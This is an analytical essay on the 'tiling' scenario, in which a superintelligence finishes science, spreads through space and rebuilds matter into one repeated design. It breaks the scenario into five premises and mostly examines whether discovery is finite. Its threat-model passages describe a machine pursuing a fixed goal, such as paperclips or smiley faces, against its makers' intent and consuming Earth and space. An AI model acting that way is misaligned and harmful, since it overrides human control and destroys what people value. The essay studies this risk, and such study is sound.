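# The "tiling" scenario: would a superintelligence finish science and then rebuild the universe to one design?

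## The scenario and its five premises

The tiling scenario describes a far future in which a superintelligence finishes scientific discovery soon after it appears, spreads through space, and turns the matter it reaches into copies of one pattern. It comes up in writing on AI risk, where the pattern is usually pointless, and in writing on the long-term future, where it is sometimes wonderful. A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Fitch starts from nearly the same definition in *Letter from Utopia*, a conversation with the philosopher Nick Bostrom: an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

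The scenario combines several claims that people usually debate separately, such as that a very capable machine could have a foolish goal, or that something could cross the distances between galaxies. People seldom debate its further assumption that science can be finished, and finished early.

### From superintelligence to a sphere of rebuilt matter

The tiling scenario begins when machines match humans at general reasoning. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, expects superintelligence to follow swiftly through further improvements in software and hardware. Such a machine would by definition outdo people at scientific analysis and invention, so it takes over research. In the scenario, research ends when the machine reaches technological maturity, the point at which it has nearly all the capabilities that physical law allows, and the machine then only has to use them.

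That means going where the matter is. The standard vehicle is the von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from the material it finds. Bostrom describes a probe that travels to a planet, sets up a manufacturing base and launches several new probes toward other stars and planets. Because each probe produces several more, whoever starts the process has to build only the first few.

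The rebuilding follows the probes. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two writers who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, end their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with a story of this kind. On the book's website, they list the technologies in the story in their answer to the question *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* One is star lifting, pulling hydrogen out of a star and fusing it in a reactor that captures almost all of the energy. Another is a computer that runs on a star's entire output. They call every item on the list speculative.

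From far away, this activity might look simple. Bostrom writes that the resources of the whole accessible universe might eventually become some kind of infrastructure. An outside observer, he says, might see "a sphere of technological structure" centered on Earth and growing evenly in every direction at a significant fraction of the speed of light. He credits the image to *Robot* (1999), a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec.

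Bostrom published two pieces called *The Future of Humanity* in 2009, and they are easy to confuse. The passage about the sphere appears only in the shorter one, a chapter of *A Companion to the Philosophy of Technology*. The longer one, an essay in *New Waves in Philosophy of Technology*, contains his conjecture that research, if it continues, will eventually yield every important capability that some possible technology could provide.

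Bostrom's sphere describes only the outside of the structure. He says that what happens inside, including what lives and experiences there would be (if any), depends on the starting conditions and on how the structure develops. The tiling scenario adds the claims that the interior is uniform and that science is finished before the probes leave, neither of which Bostrom makes.

In the longer essay, Bostrom argues that one can sensibly claim to know the end of such a process without knowing the middle. One may have no idea where a traveler will be an hour into her journey and still know that she will have arrived after five hours. Yudkowsky and Soares reason about technology in the same way. They think it is hard to predict which devices a superintelligence would invent, but easier to predict that its devices "would run close to the physical limits". The traveler's arrival is predictable because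 she has a destination, and the tiling scenario takes for granted that science has one too.

### Smiley faces and paperclips

An early use of the word "tiled" appears in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a draft chapter that Yudkowsky circulated in 2006. He was criticizing a 2001 article by Bill Hibbard, who had proposed building superintelligent machines on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act so as to collect reward. Yudkowsky imagined a machine that worked to produce whatever a neural network classified as a smiling face. If the network classified a tiny picture of a smiley face the same way as a smiling human, he asked, would the galaxy "end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces" (quoted in Hibbard 2006, *Reply to AIRisk*)?

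"Tiling" is a good metaphor here because a tiled floor has no bare patches and its pieces are all alike. The word therefore implies two predictions, full coverage and endless repetition, and a reader can accept one without the other.

Hibbard considered the example theatrical. He wrote that it assumes a machine clever enough to control a galaxy but too stupid to tell a drawing from a face. He added that even simple networks can learn that distinction, and that face recognition systems of the time were already identifying particular people on surveillance video.

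Part of this objection fails, because a machine may be able to tell a drawing from a face and still pursue drawings if its goal rewards them. A machine's final goal is what it pursues as an end in itself and not as a means to something else. Greater intelligence makes a system better at reaching its final goal, but whether it also changes that goal is a separate question. Hibbard himself describes reinforcement learning as a framework that separates a machine's motives from its means, which is most of what Yudkowsky needs for his argument. The other part of the objection is fairer, since people able to build a superintelligence might well be able to build a recognizer that isn't fooled by cartoons. But the machine would then fill the galaxy with something closer to real smiling faces. The two men are disagreeing about what the machine would tile the galaxy with, and Hibbard's reply doesn't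 address whether it would tile the galaxy at all.

Paperclips later became the stock example. In that version, which also goes back to Bostrom, someone gives a machine the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it converts first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclips and the means of making them. The example is deliberately silly, since nobody can mistake paperclips for a hidden good. ("Tiling agents", a term from the theory of self-modifying programs, is a different use of the word: it concerns whether a program that writes its own successor can be confident that the successor will keep its goal.)

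### What fills the space

In one version of the scenario, the tile is something like a smiley face or a paperclip, which is worthless to us and to any onlooker who does not share the machine's goal. Judged by that goal, the result is close to ideal.

Other people have imagined a tiled universe they would welcome. If pleasure is the only thing of value, and twice as many happy minds are twice as good, then the best possible universe is one filled with copies of whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure per unit of energy. As in the paperclip story, a single design is repeated everywhere, but here the people imagining it consider the result good. The broader hope that a good civilization might one day occupy a lot of space doesn't require copies. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, close their answer with the wish that "the stars would be filled with love and wonder and joy".

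In another version, the tile is computronium, which is matter arranged to compute as efficiently as physics allows. Whether it is good or bad depends on how it is used. Bostrom suggests it as one possibility for the infrastructure inside his sphere. The appeal is that computing is useful for almost any goal, so one can predict the hardware without knowing what its owner wants.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil gives the fullest account of how this might happen in *The Intelligent Universe* (2002). He divides the growth of computing into inward growth, which uses finer and finer pieces of matter to compute, and outward growth, which uses more matter. He expects inward growth to continue through molecular machinery until attempts to compute below the scale of the atom meet a barrier, after which growth has to be mainly outward. By his arithmetic, intelligence will "completely saturate our corner of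 the universe", meaning the Earth and the solar system, some time in the 22nd century, and then spread into the rest of the universe at the speed of light, or faster if there are shortcuts through space. He labels the shortcuts a conjecture.

Kurzweil's scenario differs from the paperclip story in two important ways. His expanding intelligence is human civilization merged with its machines, rather than a single system that has escaped its makers, and he leaves it free to decide whether to keep expanding. He also uses "saturate" to mean filling matter with computation, which is different from saturation of discovery, the point after which further discovery would hardly change what a system builds. A solar system made entirely of computers could still be full of researchers learning new things.

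For the same reason, computronium is the weakest form of tiling. Identical hardware can run very different programs, so a sphere of computronium might look uniform to an astronomer and still contain more variety than the Earth does now.

### The argument in five premises

Stated as an argument, the scenario rests on the following.

1. Useful discovery is finite, or at least it saturates.
2. A superintelligence gets through that discovery quickly.
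3. It can expand across the reachable universe, which is the region that a spacecraft leaving now could ever get to, given that space is expanding.
4. Its final goal stays fixed.
5. The best use of matter under that goal is one repeated pattern.

People who discuss the scenario often accept or reject it whole. That is a mistake, because its conclusions lean on different premises.

For the growing sphere, a machine needs enough science to build a working probe and a goal that more matter would serve. The sphere could grow even if the machine never finished science. If expansion turned out to be impossible, a machine confined to the solar system could still tile it.

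The prediction of a single design inside the sphere is less secure. Suppose discovery never saturates but the other premises hold. The machine sends out probes with the best design it has, and a thousand years later it finds a better one. Regions the probes have not yet reached can have the new design, but regions already built must wait for news of it, which travels no faster than light. By the time the news arrives, the machine may have improved the design again. The result is layers of different designs, somewhat like tree rings, with rebuilding going on throughout and no design ever final.

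If discovery saturates but takes a superintelligence a million years, the machine might wait until it finishes before expanding, or it might expand at once with crude designs and replace them later. Either way, the universe ends up in the same state as in the fast version. The speed of discovery therefore affects the timing and order of events but not the outcome, which depends on discovery being finite. Writers who say that a superintelligence will "soon" have perfect technology are claiming both that discovery is finite and that it will be fast, and each claim needs its own support.

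Repetition also depends on the goal. If the goals of distant colonies diverge, each colony may tile its own region with something different. Even a stable goal need not favor copies. A machine that wants as many paperclips as possible gains as much from the trillionth clip as from the first, but one that wants a single specimen of every possible kind of object gains nothing from a second specimen. It would fill the same space without repetition.

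| Conclusion | What it needs |
|---|---|
| The machine soon knows nearly everything that is useful to it | Premises 1 and 2 |
| Rebuilt matter spreads across the reachable universe | Premise 3, and a goal that more matter serves |
| In the end every region has the same form | Premises 1, 3, 4 and 5 |
| Every region gets that form on the first visit, with no later upgrades | All five |
| The uniform region is worthless | Premises 1, 3, 4 and 5, and a judgment about the goal |

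Premise 3 implicitly assumes that the machine can expand across the whole reachable universe without meeting anyone able to stop it. Bostrom calls a world order with only one independent agent at the highest level a singleton, and the tiling scenario normally assumes one. His chapter also mentions the alternative of a race among several parties to colonize space, and Yudkowsky and Soares allow for an encounter with aliens hundreds of millions of years from now. Several expanding powers might form several spheres, or one sphere with borders inside it, and each power would face choices that a lone machine would not.

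### Who says that science ends early

Writers rarely state the premises about discovery explicitly. They usually imply them with a phrase like "mature technology" or "the limits of physics", then discuss what the machine does next. A few have come close to stating them outright.

The clearest statement of the idea comes from Dwarkesh Patel, who was giving it up. In the *Michael Nielsen* episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, which he hosts, Patel told his guest, a physicist who helped found quantum computing, that he had never before questioned the assumption that "science is this thing you do relatively early on in the history of civilization". On this view, a civilization spends a couple of hundred years working out the basics of how the universe operates, and then it has science, the same science that every other civilization would end up with. Patel was speaking of civilizations in general,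 not of superintelligence, but his old assumption contains all of premise 1. It also makes premise 2 look almost trivial, because if people could finish science in a few centuries, a much faster mind would need far less time.

Kurzweil had said something similar in 2002, while arguing that we are probably alone. He claimed that once a civilization reaches the stage of Charles Babbage's mechanical calculating engines, "it's only a matter of a few centuries" before it masters nanotechnology and fills its part of the cosmos with intelligence. He also held that if shortcuts through space exist, a sufficiently intelligent civilization will find them. This is a strong claim about discovery, because it assumes that intelligence will inevitably find whatever nature permits.

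Bostrom comes nearest to stating the premises for superintelligence. In a remark published by the entrepreneur Vikas Shah, he speaks of "that whole panoply of physically possible technologies" and says that superintelligence could realize it "in short order" because invention would take less time. Developments that once seemed millennia away might arrive soon after the transition to machine intelligence. On this account, physics fixes the set of possible technologies, and a superintelligence works through them quickly. However, Bostrom says only that this "could" happen, and he says it in a short remark, not a worked-out argument.

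Yudkowsky and Soares predict that a superintelligence would work near the physical limits. This implies that useful technology has limits and that the machine would get close to them, though they add that how close does not matter for their purposes.

It is easier to defend the narrower claim that engineers would fairly quickly reach the limits of material properties such as strength and heat resistance. *The Future*, a personal web page about the stages of evolution to come, bases this claim on the engineer Eric Drexler's point that clever arrangements of atoms cannot greatly improve those properties. Drexler thought the best arrangements for such purposes are probably simple and regular. The claim seems right, and it lends some support to premise 5, since a tile would ideally have a simple, regular design. But it covers only goals that depend on a property of a material. Designing a mind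 or an economy is not obviously such a goal, and it would take a further argument to show that discovery has a limit because the strength of a cable does.

Some of the confidence may come from misreading a much-repeated line by the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make. Good meant that the machine would take over the inventing, not that inventing would stop.

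Other forecasts of fast progress do not predict that it will end. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published by the research organization Forethought, argues that AI able to substitute for human researchers would drive a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. How long it would take to finish at that tenfold pace depends on how much work remains. The couple of hundred years of work that Patel once had in mind would take about twenty years, while a million years of work would take a hundred thousand.

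Nielsen told Patel that the tree of possible science and technology is probably much bigger than we realize, and he guessed that nobody, human or otherwise, will ever explore most of it.

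## What it would mean for discovery to be finished

Patel's old assumption and Nielsen's guess could both be right, even though they sound like opposites, because Patel had in mind the basic workings of the universe and Nielsen was talking about everything one can do with them. Words like "science" and "discovery" cover at least five things that could run out at different times: the fundamental laws of physics, basic capabilities, particular designs, mathematics, and facts about particular places and histories.

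### Five things that could run out

The fundamental laws of physics are the best candidate for a finite list of discoveries, and physicists may already have completed part of it. In *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, Carroll (2021) argues that we completely know the laws underlying everyday life, by which he means the energies, densities and temperatures that a typical person encounters. This includes the physics needed to explain sunlight but excludes black holes, dark matter and the early universe.

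*Physics of Everday Life* (2019), a post on the Computational Complexity blog, answers an earlier version of Carroll's claim by pointing out that the ancient Greeks probably believed the same, as did physicists after Newton. Carroll's paper replies that nothing in Newton's law of gravity indicated where it would fail. It might have failed for very weak gravity or for very fast objects, and only experiments could show that strong gravity was the problem. A modern quantum field theory, by contrast, specifies the energies at which it applies. Undiscovered particles may well exist, but experiments already imply that they are too heavy, too rare or too weakly interacting to affect daily life. Carroll adds that he is not predicting the end of physics, and that we don't know how close we are to knowing everything.

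Even a complete set of laws would leave most questions open. Laughlin and Pines (2000), in *The Theory of Everything*, describe such a theory as a set of equations covering every phenomenon anyone has observed or ever will. They say physicists already have the equations for everyday purposes, but that no computer will ever solve them accurately for more than about ten particles. "Ever" may be too strong, since a large quantum computer could simulate many such systems directly, but someone would still have to work out which systems were worth simulating. The physicist Philip Anderson argued more generally, in an essay excerpted in *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence*, that being able to reduce everything to simple laws does not mean we can reconstruct the universe from them.

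Computing is the clearest example. In the 1930s Alan Turing, Alonzo Church and others worked out what it means for a machine to compute, and on the Dwarkesh Podcast Nielsen calls their work the field's theory of everything. Public-key cryptography, which arrived in the 1970s, lets two people who have never met exchange secrets over a line that anyone can tap. Each publishes a key that locks messages and keeps private the key that unlocks them. It required no rule that Turing and Church lacked, yet it took about forty years to find. Nielsen says the same of the ideas behind cryptocurrency, which let strangers maintain a shared ledger. He also recalls a story told by the computer scientist Donald Knuth. In the 1960s a mathematician told Knuth to come back when computer science had a thousand deep theorems, and decades later Knuth remarked that it clearly did.

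A much faster mind might have gone from Turing's rules to public-key cryptography in an afternoon. The example shows that someone can know the rules without knowing their consequences, but it doesn't show how long a superintelligence would take to work those consequences out.

A basic capability is something technology lets people do, such as reach another star, rather than a particular device for doing it. Bostrom conjectures that continued research would eventually yield every important capability, and discovery would be finished in that sense. The list of capabilities looks short if we describe them broadly, but much depends on the description. People could send secret messages in antiquity, but nobody could send a secret to a stranger over a tapped line before the 1970s, and few people had thought of wanting to. Phases of matter raise the same difficulty. Schools teach three or four,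 but physicists have added superconductors, superfluids, Bose-Einstein condensates and several kinds of quantum Hall system. Nielsen expects many more, some of them made to order. A new phase can make possible a capability that nobody had thought to list.

Specific designs far outnumber capabilities. People achieved powered flight in 1903, and engineers are still designing new airplanes. Most possible designs differ only trivially from one another, since moving one rivet by a millimeter technically produces a new airplane.

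Mathematics is endless in an equally trivial way, since every correct addition of two whole numbers is a mathematical truth and there is no last one. Finishing mathematics would therefore have to mean running out of mathematics that anyone has a reason to want, rather than having a proof of everything.

Facts about particular places and histories, such as the position of every grain of sand on Mars this morning, are limited in number but impossible to collect in full. Lloyd estimates in *Computational capacity of the universe* that all the matter in the observable universe could register about 10⁹⁰ bits of information, and that doing so would take every degree of freedom of every particle. (Including gravity might raise the limit to 10¹²⁰ bits, but Lloyd warns that a firm answer needs a quantum theory of gravity.) A complete record of the universe would take up the whole universe as storage,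 leaving nothing to read it, and new events would keep happening. This kind of discovery will never end, but most of the facts left to find are too dull to keep science interesting.

### Weighing discoveries instead of counting them

We can't use a count of discoveries to determine whether discovery ends. The count depends on how we divide them, since a mathematician can publish one theorem or break it into ten smaller ones. Counting also gives a new addition problem the same weight as the theory of evolution.

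Kaarel Hänni, who writes about thinking and AI alignment, offers a better picture by comparing progress to collecting pieces of different masses. A collector can pick up only finitely many pieces in a finite time. If mass stands for importance, what matters is the total mass of all the pieces. If infinitely many pieces have a finite total mass, the collector can come as close as she likes to having all of it. Hänni calls a pursuit infinite only if the total is infinite too, and believes that mathematics qualifies. Hänni leaves open how to measure the masses and whether the measure should change as understanding grows.

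Three simple cases show how much depends on the masses. Suppose discoveries come in order of importance and the first is worth 1.

If the nth discovery is worth 1/n², the first is worth 1, the second a quarter and the third a ninth, and the infinite series adds up to about 1.645. The first 10 discoveries account for about 94 percent of that total, and the first 100 for more than 99 percent. People would go on making discoveries forever, but the later ones would add very little value.

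If every discovery is instead worth the same, infinitely more value lies ahead however many discoveries a civilization has made.

The third case, where the nth discovery is worth 1/n, lies between these. The total value has no limit, but its growth eventually slows almost to a stop. The third and fourth discoveries together are worth at least half as much as the first, and so are the next four, and the next eight. Further discoveries can always add another half, but each half takes twice as many discoveries as the one before. Doubling the value of the first 10 discoveries takes about 200 discoveries in all. Doubling it again takes about 69,000, and a third doubling takes more than 8 billion.

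| Value of the nth discovery | First 10 | First 200 | First 69,000 | All of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n² | 1.55 | 1.64 | 1.645 | 1.645 |
| 1/n | 2.93 | 5.88 | 11.7 | No limit |
| 1 | 10 | 200 | 69,000 | No limit |

Ever smaller findings don't guarantee that science approaches a final version. In the 1/n case, findings also shrink toward nothing, but their total grows without limit. A common line of thought overlooks this. Today in Science History's *Nicholas Rescher* page reproduces a passage in which the philosopher describes a view of science as something like geography, where explorers map the continents first and then fill in ever smaller gaps, and the map approaches a final version. Geography may well work that way, but to know whether science converges, we would need to know how fast its findings shrink.

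Some evidence suggests that real research resembles the 1/n case. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Part 4* of a series on prioritizing research, proposes a "law of logarithmic returns", under which the total benefits in a field with many unrelated problems grow roughly as the logarithm of the resources invested. The 1/n case gives the same result if each discovery takes the same effort. Rescher had reached a similar law in 1978 by observing that first-rate discoveries arrived at a steady rate while resources for science grew exponentially. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of new drugs, which American regulators have approved at a roughly constant rate despite exponentially rising spending, though he grants that there may be other causes.

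Under this law, research looks stalled only if effort stays constant. While effort grows exponentially, progress looks steady, which may be why few people feel that science has slowed to a crawl. But effort can't grow exponentially forever. A civilization can't spread faster than light, so the matter it can use grows at most as the cube of time, and its returns would then grow only as the logarithm of time.

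The law is less useful for judging whether discovery ends, because data from the middle of a field's development can't show whether the field has an end. Cotton-Barratt expects the law to hold over "a reasonable range" and to break down at the start of a field, when returns may be higher, and at the end, when they may be lower.

The three cases also assume that the best discoveries come first. Nielsen doubts this, and compares science to the dessert table at a wedding. Guests take the best desserts early, so the choice gets worse unless someone keeps restocking the table. New fields restock science. Computer science, for instance, grew out of obscure questions in logic, and suddenly there were important things for beginners to find. A discovery's value can also change. Public-key cryptography would have been worth little in 1936, when there were no computer networks to use it on. So we can't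 work out the rest of the series from the terms so far.

### Finite and still inexhaustible

A finite list can still be too long for anyone to finish, as the number of possible proteins shows. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which normally come in 20 kinds, so a chain of 100 has 20¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10¹³⁰. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of AI-Driven De Novo Protein Design*, compare this with the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. According to *Synthetic biology for the directed evolution of protein biocatalysts*, a collection of proteins with the mass of the Earth would contain at most 3.3 × 10⁴⁷ different sequences.

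Checking the proteins by computer instead of making them would not help enough. Lloyd starts from a theorem in quantum mechanics that a system's energy limits how many elementary operations it can perform per second. He applies the limit to all the matter from which information could have reached us since the Big Bang and multiplies by the age of the universe. He finds that a computer made of all that matter could have done at most about 10¹²⁰ operations so far. By his generous estimate, actual computers had done fewer than 10³² when he was writing, in the early 2000s. *The Observer World* (2026) repeats the calculation and gets about 10¹²¹, though its starting figures give a result closer to 10¹²⁰.

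Even if checking a protein took only one operation, which is far too few, Lloyd's cosmic computer would have checked one protein in ten billion. His bound covers only the past, and a computer that ran much longer could do more. But a chain of 200 amino acids has about 10²⁶⁰ possible sequences, and many real proteins are longer.

The obvious reply is that a good search does not test every possibility. If each of the 100 positions contributed independently to how well a protein works, we could try the 20 options at each position in turn and find the best of all 10¹³⁰ sequences in about 2,000 tests. In real proteins the positions affect one another, which makes the search harder, but there are other regularities to exploit. *Machine Learning for Protein Engineering* credits the biologist John Maynard Smith with observing that natural selection could not work unless functional proteins had other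 functional proteins as neighbors. An engineer can therefore start with a protein that does a job badly and improve it step by step. The AI methods that Zhang and colleagues review narrow the search in other ways, for instance by generating a suitable shape first and then looking for a sequence that will fold into it.

Dryden, Thomson and White (2008), in *How much of protein sequence space has been explored by life*, go further and dismiss 10¹³⁰ as a straw man. They argue that the exact identity of most amino acids in a protein makes no difference. If all that matters is whether each one attracts or repels water, a chain of 100 has about 10³⁰ relevantly different forms. If only the surface matters, the number falls to about 10¹⁰. They estimate that life has produced between 4 × 10²¹ and 4 × 10⁴³ sequences, and conclude that it may already have explored every kind of protein that matters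 in practice.

The relevant space of proteins is much smaller than 10¹³⁰ sequences, but the conclusion drawn from this looks too strong. Zhang and colleagues recount how researchers in 2003 designed Top7, a protein with a fold not observed in nature. They believe that, although the known folds may be close to a complete set, vast regions of useful proteins remain unexplored because new functions mostly come from rearranging existing parts. A modest number of basic shapes could therefore have a great many uses.

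Clever search also needs some structure to exploit. Cipher designers try to remove that structure, so that a nearly correct key is no more useful than a random one and an attacker has to try every key. We can therefore learn little about how hard a search will be from the size of the space alone. A superintelligence might quickly find an excellent design among 10¹³⁰ if similar designs perform similarly, but it could fail in a far smaller space if they don't.

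Finding a design that works is also different from understanding it. Nielsen compares natural proteins to an immense library of machines that we have only begun to read. He says researchers have written tens of thousands of papers on hemoglobin and related molecules, and we still don't understand them. A builder can stop at the first design that works well enough, even though a scientist may want to study all the others.

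### Saturation

The tiling scenario requires only that discovery be saturated, meaning that learning more would hardly change what the machine builds, even if it remains ignorant of nearly everything. For a fixed goal and a fixed supply of matter and energy, let K be what the machine knows, and let V(K) measure how well the best design it can produce with that knowledge serves the goal. Let V* be the ceiling on V(K), the lowest value it would never exceed whatever the machine went on to learn. Discovery has saturated to within a fraction ε when V(K) is at least (1 − ε) × V*.

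How small ε has to be depends on how much value the machine loses by changing the design. If rebuilding a finished region would lose 2 percent of its value, a machine within 1 percent of the ceiling will leave that region alone. In a new region there is nothing to tear down, so the machine might use a slightly better design there. The universe would then be filled with slightly different versions of the same thing. For every region to match exactly, ε must be close to zero.

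By this definition, saturation can occur while discovery remains unfinished in all five senses. A machine that makes paperclips can leave most of mathematics unexplored and never learn the history of the planets it dismantles. It doesn't need to examine every possible factory if it has one that is nearly as good as possible. There may even be infinitely many discoveries left, as long as none of them would improve its paperclip production.

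On the other hand, a single missing discovery can prevent saturation. Carroll's claim to complete knowledge covers only everyday conditions, while a machine that takes stars apart would work far outside them. If dark matter can be turned into paperclips, a machine that doesn't know how will make far fewer than it could. The machine may not know this, since it is hard to judge how much a discovery would matter before making it. Physical limits can sometimes rule out further improvement. Lloyd notes that existing quantum computers already reach the maximum speed for the energy they use, so no later discovery will make them faster on the same energy unless the underlying theory is wrong.

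Slow progress is not evidence of saturation either. Suppose the value of what a machine can build grows as in the 1/n case, and that it can make at most 10¹²⁰ discoveries, one for each operation in Lloyd's estimate. Together, those discoveries would be worth about 95 times as much as the first 10. After 69,000 discoveries, progress would have almost stopped, but the machine would have only about 4 percent of the value within its reach.

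How soon knowledge saturates depends most on the goal. Making as many paperclips as possible is close to the ideal case for early saturation. If the goal specifies what counts as a paperclip, there is a lightest permissible clip, and a given mass of material can yield only so many. A machine that already turns 99 percent of its material into the lightest clips can make at most about 1 percent more from that material, whatever it learns. Better probes might still bring it more material, so its knowledge of space travel may take longer to saturate than its knowledge of clips.

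Now suppose the machine's goal is to produce interesting mathematics. A second copy of a proof adds nothing, so the machine has to keep making discoveries to make further progress. Whether it ever runs out of things to discover depends on which of the three cases describes mathematics and on how broad the machine's interests are. Hänni points out that mathematics may look finite to someone who only wants a proof of one particular theorem.

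Even the mathematical machine might settle on one computer design and use identical copies of it to prove new theorems forever. The design would stay fixed only if new mathematics never suggested a better way to think that required a different kind of computer. Hänni expects that it would, arguing that mathematics, thinking and technology are either all finite or all infinite.

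## Arguments that discovery comes to an end

### The technological completion conjecture

People who expect technology to be complete one day often appeal to the technological completion conjecture, which Bostrom proposed in the longer of his two pieces called *The Future of Humanity*. He conjectures that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", then "all important basic capabilities ...".

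On this view, what people research first makes no difference to what they can do in the end. Funding one field instead of another brings some capabilities sooner, but Bostrom expects the neglected ones to follow anyway, either by an indirect route or because better instruments and wider understanding eventually make them achievable with very little effort.

In a footnote, he compares research to pouring sand into a box. The box's volume is large but finite, and it represents all the basic capabilities that technology could provide. The way someone pours the sand determines where the piles build up and how fast, but anyone who keeps pouring will eventually fill the box.

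The picture explains why the order of research might not matter, but it gives no reason to think the box is finite, because Bostrom assumes that from the start. If the box were infinite, someone could pour forever and leave most of it empty.

The conjecture could be true even if the list of capabilities were endless. Suppose researchers attain one capability a year, in order. Every capability then has a year in which researchers attain it, as Bostrom says, but there is no year by which they have attained them all. To conclude from the conjecture that technology will be finished, one must also assume that the list is finite.

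The words "important basic" make that addition easier to believe, since they exclude the endless trivial variations on an airplane. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, an encyclopedia-style entry, omits them and refers to "all possible technological capabilities allowed by the laws of physics". This broader claim is much less likely to be true.

Bostrom names two ways his version could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort. Or it might depend on a technology that people could have developed but never do, even though research continues.

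Bostrom argues later in the essay that difficulty usually only delays progress, provided people can divide a problem into steps that they can manage one at a time. The exception would be an enormously complex system that tolerates no errors, which nobody could reach by trial and error or assemble from parts tested separately. He doubts that such barriers could hold humanity near its present condition, since they would have to block biotechnology, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence and every other way forward. But his conjecture would be false if even one barrier permanently blocked one important capability.

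A possible technology seems more likely to remain undeveloped forever if one superintelligence is in charge than if billions of people are. Among billions of people, someone will try almost anything. A machine with one goal would have no reason to explore a subject that seemed useless to it, and it might be wrong about which subjects are useless.

Bostrom's conjecture also doesn't specify when discovery would end. When he discusses whether technology might level off, he explicitly sets timescales aside. A civilization that took ten billion years to attain its last capability would confirm the conjecture as well as one that took a decade, so the conjecture doesn't support the premise that a superintelligence would finish quickly.

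### Physical ceilings

Known physics gives better evidence that some kinds of progress must stop. No signal or spacecraft can travel faster than light, about 300,000 kilometers a second. Einstein's formula E = mc² limits the energy anyone can get from a kilogram of matter to 9 × 10¹⁶ joules.

Heat engines also have a maximum efficiency. A heat engine takes heat from something hot, turns part of it into useful work and releases the rest into something colder. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot found that the maximum depends only on the two temperatures. In modern terms it is 1 − T_cold/T_hot, with both temperatures measured from absolute zero.

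The physicist Rolf Landauer published a similar limit for computing in 1961. Erasing one bit of information releases at least k × T × ln 2 of energy as heat, where T is the temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree) and ln 2 is about 0.69.

Present technology is close to some of these limits and far from others. The best gas-fired power stations burn fuel at about 1,600 °C (1,870 kelvin) and release heat into surroundings at about 300 kelvin. Carnot's limit for those temperatures is 84 percent. The stations convert about 64 percent of the fuel's energy into electricity, so no improvement could get more than about 1.3 times as much electricity from the same fuel at the same temperatures.

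Landauer's minimum for erasing a bit at room temperature is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that went on sale in 2022, uses up to 700 watts and can perform about 10¹⁵ simple arithmetic operations a second, so each operation uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, some 240 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. But one operation erases many bits. If it erases a thousand, the chip uses about 240,000 times the minimum energy per bit.

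A limit can also turn out to apply more narrowly than people thought. Lloyd recounts in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that in the 1950s John von Neumann suspected that every logical operation must release the amount of heat given by Landauer's formula. Landauer showed instead that only operations that lose information must do so, and in 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any computation without such operations. Similarly, Carnot's limit applies only to heat engines, so engineers can avoid it by building a fuel cell, which turns chemical energy directly into electricity.

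A limit also does not imply that anyone will reach it. Lloyd calculates that a one-kilogram computer using all the energy in its mass could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, but he warns that engineers may not reach such limits, however ingenious they become.

If a fixed measure has a ceiling, performance on it must eventually stop improving, but there may still be new things to build below the ceiling. The compact disc, which went on sale in 1982, can reproduce essentially every frequency that people can hear. Recording has had almost no room to improve on that measure since then, but musicians have still recorded plenty of new music. Similarly, a civilization with the fastest possible computers would still have to decide what to run on them.

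What a civilization measures may also change. Anders Sandberg, who has spent years on a book about what physics would let a civilization do, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he concentrates on physical limits partly because nobody knows what future people will want. He also suspects that some kinds of value have yet to appear. Pleasure, pain and a sense of justice did not exist until there were creatures capable of them, and later minds may care about things we cannot conceive of. If so, a civilization might come within one percent of the limit on everything it now measures and still have its most important discoveries ahead.

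A machine whose final goal never changes has a permanent measure of progress. If matter and energy limit how well it can do by that measure, its progress has to level off. Assuming a fixed goal therefore makes it easier to defend the premise that useful discovery is finite. It would be a mistake, though, to defend the premise this way and then apply it to a civilization whose goals develop.

Another physical argument is that a machine can't have new thoughts forever if it can use only a finite amount of matter and that matter has only finitely many distinguishable states. Bostrom notes that a closed system with finitely many possible states must either settle into one of them or repeat itself. Sandberg applies the same reasoning to people who live for an extremely long time, and concludes that their minds would have to keep growing.

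This is a good argument that discovery within a limited region eventually ends, but as with proteins, a finite list can be too long to finish. A memory of only 1,000 bits has about 10³⁰¹ possible states. The machine would run out of energy long before it ran out of states, so research would stop with most possible discoveries still unmade.

### Predicting inventions before anyone can make them

A ceiling shows what mature technology can't do. To find out what it could do, people use exploratory engineering, working out from known physics what could be built, even if no one can build it yet. Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, called the method "theoretical applied science" in 1992. Bostrom considers it arguably the best way to judge whether an imagined technology is feasible.

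The method has had some successes. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) describes how Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, argued in 1903 that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. A rocket first reached space 41 years later. Tsiolkovsky derived an equation relating a rocket's final speed to the speed of its exhaust and the share of its weight that is fuel. The fuel needed rises exponentially as the exhaust gets slower.

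With his equation, Tsiolkovsky could work out how much the choice of fuel matters without building a rocket. Escaping the Earth's gravity takes a speed of 11.2 kilometers a second, ignoring losses such as air resistance. Burning liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen can produce exhaust at about 4.5 kilometers a second, so the rocket must weigh about 12 times as much at launch as it does when the fuel runs out. A gunpowder rocket could not realistically escape, because its exhaust moves at only about 1 kilometer a second and it would have to start out about 73,000 times as heavy as it finished.

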